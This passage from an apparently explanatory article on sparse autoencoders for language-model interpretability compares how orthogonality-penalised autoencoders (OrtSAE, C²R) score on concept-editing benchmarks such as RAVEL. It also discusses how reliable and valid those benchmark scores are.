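| λ | Text preserved | Divergence in latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 0.000001 | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 0.00001 | 0.730 | 0.235 |
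| 0.0001 | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strongest penalty gave slightly better results than no penalty, but both intermediate settings gave worse ones. The penalty's clearest benefit was therefore that the intended change took effect more often. The correct answers are only weak evidence that the change was isolated because, as the researchers point out, a person's name doesn't affect the calculation.

Tests with other concepts were also mixed. When the researchers swapped animals instead of names, the new animal appeared about as often with the strongest penalty as without one (93.4% versus 90.6%), but more answers were correct with the penalty (72.5% versus 62.8%). Swapping locations was less informative because solutions often do not mention the place. On Llama 3.2 1B, stronger penalties again made the new name appear more often, and the two strongest also removed the old name more reliably.

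The paper supports its method with a theorem that limits the average gap between an ideal edit and the actual one. When an edit raises latent j by δ, the part of this limit that depends on the edit is proportional to

δ² × the sum of (dⱼ · dₖ)² over all k ≠ j

For 65,536 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, this sum averages about 28.4δ². The Welch bound keeps the average from falling below 27.4δ², so a penalty can hardly reduce it below the value for random directions. The theorem also treats the dictionary's directions as the true concepts. For the rotated dictionary, the sum is zero even though each latent changes both "red" and "square".

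### Three benchmark tests

SAEBench includes three tests of whether latents can change or remove one concept without affecting others. One of them, RAVEL, uses facts about entities, such as a city's country, continent and language. A researcher might transfer selected latents from the activation for "Tokyo" to the one for "Paris", then check whether the model now places Paris in Asia but still gives its language as French. Jin and colleagues describe the score as the average of how often the target attribute changes (cause) and how often the other attributes stay the same (isolation). An edit that did nothing would score 0 on cause and 1 on isolation, for an average of 0.5.

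The spurious correlation removal test starts with a deliberately biased classifier. All the doctors in its training data might be men, for example, so it can identify doctors by their gender. The test removes the latents most associated with gender and measures the classifier's accuracy on balanced data. The score is the fraction of the accuracy gap between the biased classifier and an unbiased one that the removal closes. If accuracy rises from 70% to 74% and an unbiased classifier reaches 90%, the score is 0.2.

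Targeted probe perturbation uses a separate classifier for each of several related classes, such as four professions. It removes the latents that matter most to one classifier, then subtracts the average accuracy loss of the other classifiers from the loss of that one. If the targeted classifier loses 20 percentage points and the other three lose 5 on average, the score is 0.15. Of the three tests, only RAVEL measures changes in the language model's own answers.

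Jin and colleagues ran the two classifier tests on autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with an average of 100 active latents.

| Autoencoder | Spurious correlation removal | Targeted probe perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.0481 | 0.0038 |
| BatchTopK | 0.0353 | 0.0045 |
| OrtSAE | 0.0859 | 0.0061 |
| C²R | 0.1047 | 0.0226 |
| Matryoshka | 0.1172 | 0.0370 |

Both penalised autoencoders did better than the ordinary ones on both tests, but not as well as the Matryoshka autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues found the same order when they compared OrtSAE with BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders. On layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, OrtSAE scored 0.322 for spurious correlation removal, compared with 0.308 for BatchTopK and 0.385 for Matryoshka. On Llama-3-8B, OrtSAE scored 0.151, compared with 0.103 for BatchTopK and 0.191 for Matryoshka.

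On RAVEL, Jin and colleagues found that C²R performed about as well as BatchTopK, and Korznikov and colleagues found no difference between OrtSAE, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders.

### How reliable the scores are

Chanin measured how much these scores vary by chance, repeating each test five times on the same Gemma Scope autoencoder. For spurious correlation removal with ten latents removed, the usual setting, two single scores had to differ by about 0.031 for the difference to be reliable. By that standard, OrtSAE's lead over BatchTopK is large enough in the table above and on Llama-3-8B, but its 0.014 lead on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B is too small, as is C²R's lead over OrtSAE. The threshold is rough because it varies between autoencoders and does not account for differences between training runs.

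For targeted probe perturbation, the threshold is about 0.004 when the test removes two latents and about 0.039 when it removes ten. C²R's lead of 0.018 over BatchTopK could therefore be reliable or well within the noise, depending on how many latents were removed.

A more serious problem is that a higher score may not indicate a better dictionary. Chanin also ran both tests on 35 autoencoders trained on artificial data with known concepts. With ten latents removed, dictionaries closer to the true directions tended to score higher on spurious correlation removal (rank correlation 0.65). But a perfect dictionary, with an encoder that returned the exact strengths, scored lower than 11 of the trained ones. With 500 latents removed, the correlation reversed (−0.64). Targeted probe perturbation scores with ten latents removed had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the directions (−0.03).

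In some settings, the scores also fell unexpectedly during training on Gemma-2-2B. Spurious correlation removal scores fell for both BatchTopK autoencoders when the test removed ten latents, and targeted probe perturbation scores fell for every autoencoder when the test removed 50 or more. The gains of OrtSAE and C²R on these two tests are therefore weak evidence that their concepts are easier to change independently.

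The tests can at least reveal a severely damaged decoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions among the latents of another Gemma Scope autoencoder, both scores fell to about zero, and the RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. The sparse probing score, which measures only detection, stayed at about 0.86. Detection depends only on the encoder, so a dictionary can detect concepts well even when its latents are useless for changing them.

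RAVEL is the steadiest of the three. Its threshold for a reliable difference was 0.004, and it was one of the few scores that differed reliably between similar Matryoshka autoencoders. Its two parts, cause and isolation, each had a standard deviation of almost 0.02 between runs, compared with 0.001 for their average, so a rise in one nearly always came with a fall in the other. Chanin could not check RAVEL against known concepts, because it needs a real language model to answer the questions.

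The lack of improvement on RAVEL should therefore count for more than the gains on the other two tests, but it does not prove that penalties have no benefit. Because RAVEL can use several latents to change one attribute, it may miss the benefit of gathering a divided concept into one latent. That benefit matters more to someone who edits a single latent. For example, Zhang and Wang's latents for "the" and possessives had similar effects on the next word, so removing one could leave the other producing the same effect elsewhere.

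*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024) uses a supervised method, distributed alignment search, as its upper reference for this kind of test. The method learns a rotation of the activation, so its directions are perpendicular from the start, but the rotation is initially random and no direction has a particular meaning. Directions come to represent an attribute only because training optimizes the rotation so that swapping their values between inputs changes that attribute. Neither OrtSAE nor C²R has a training term that measures the effects of an edit.
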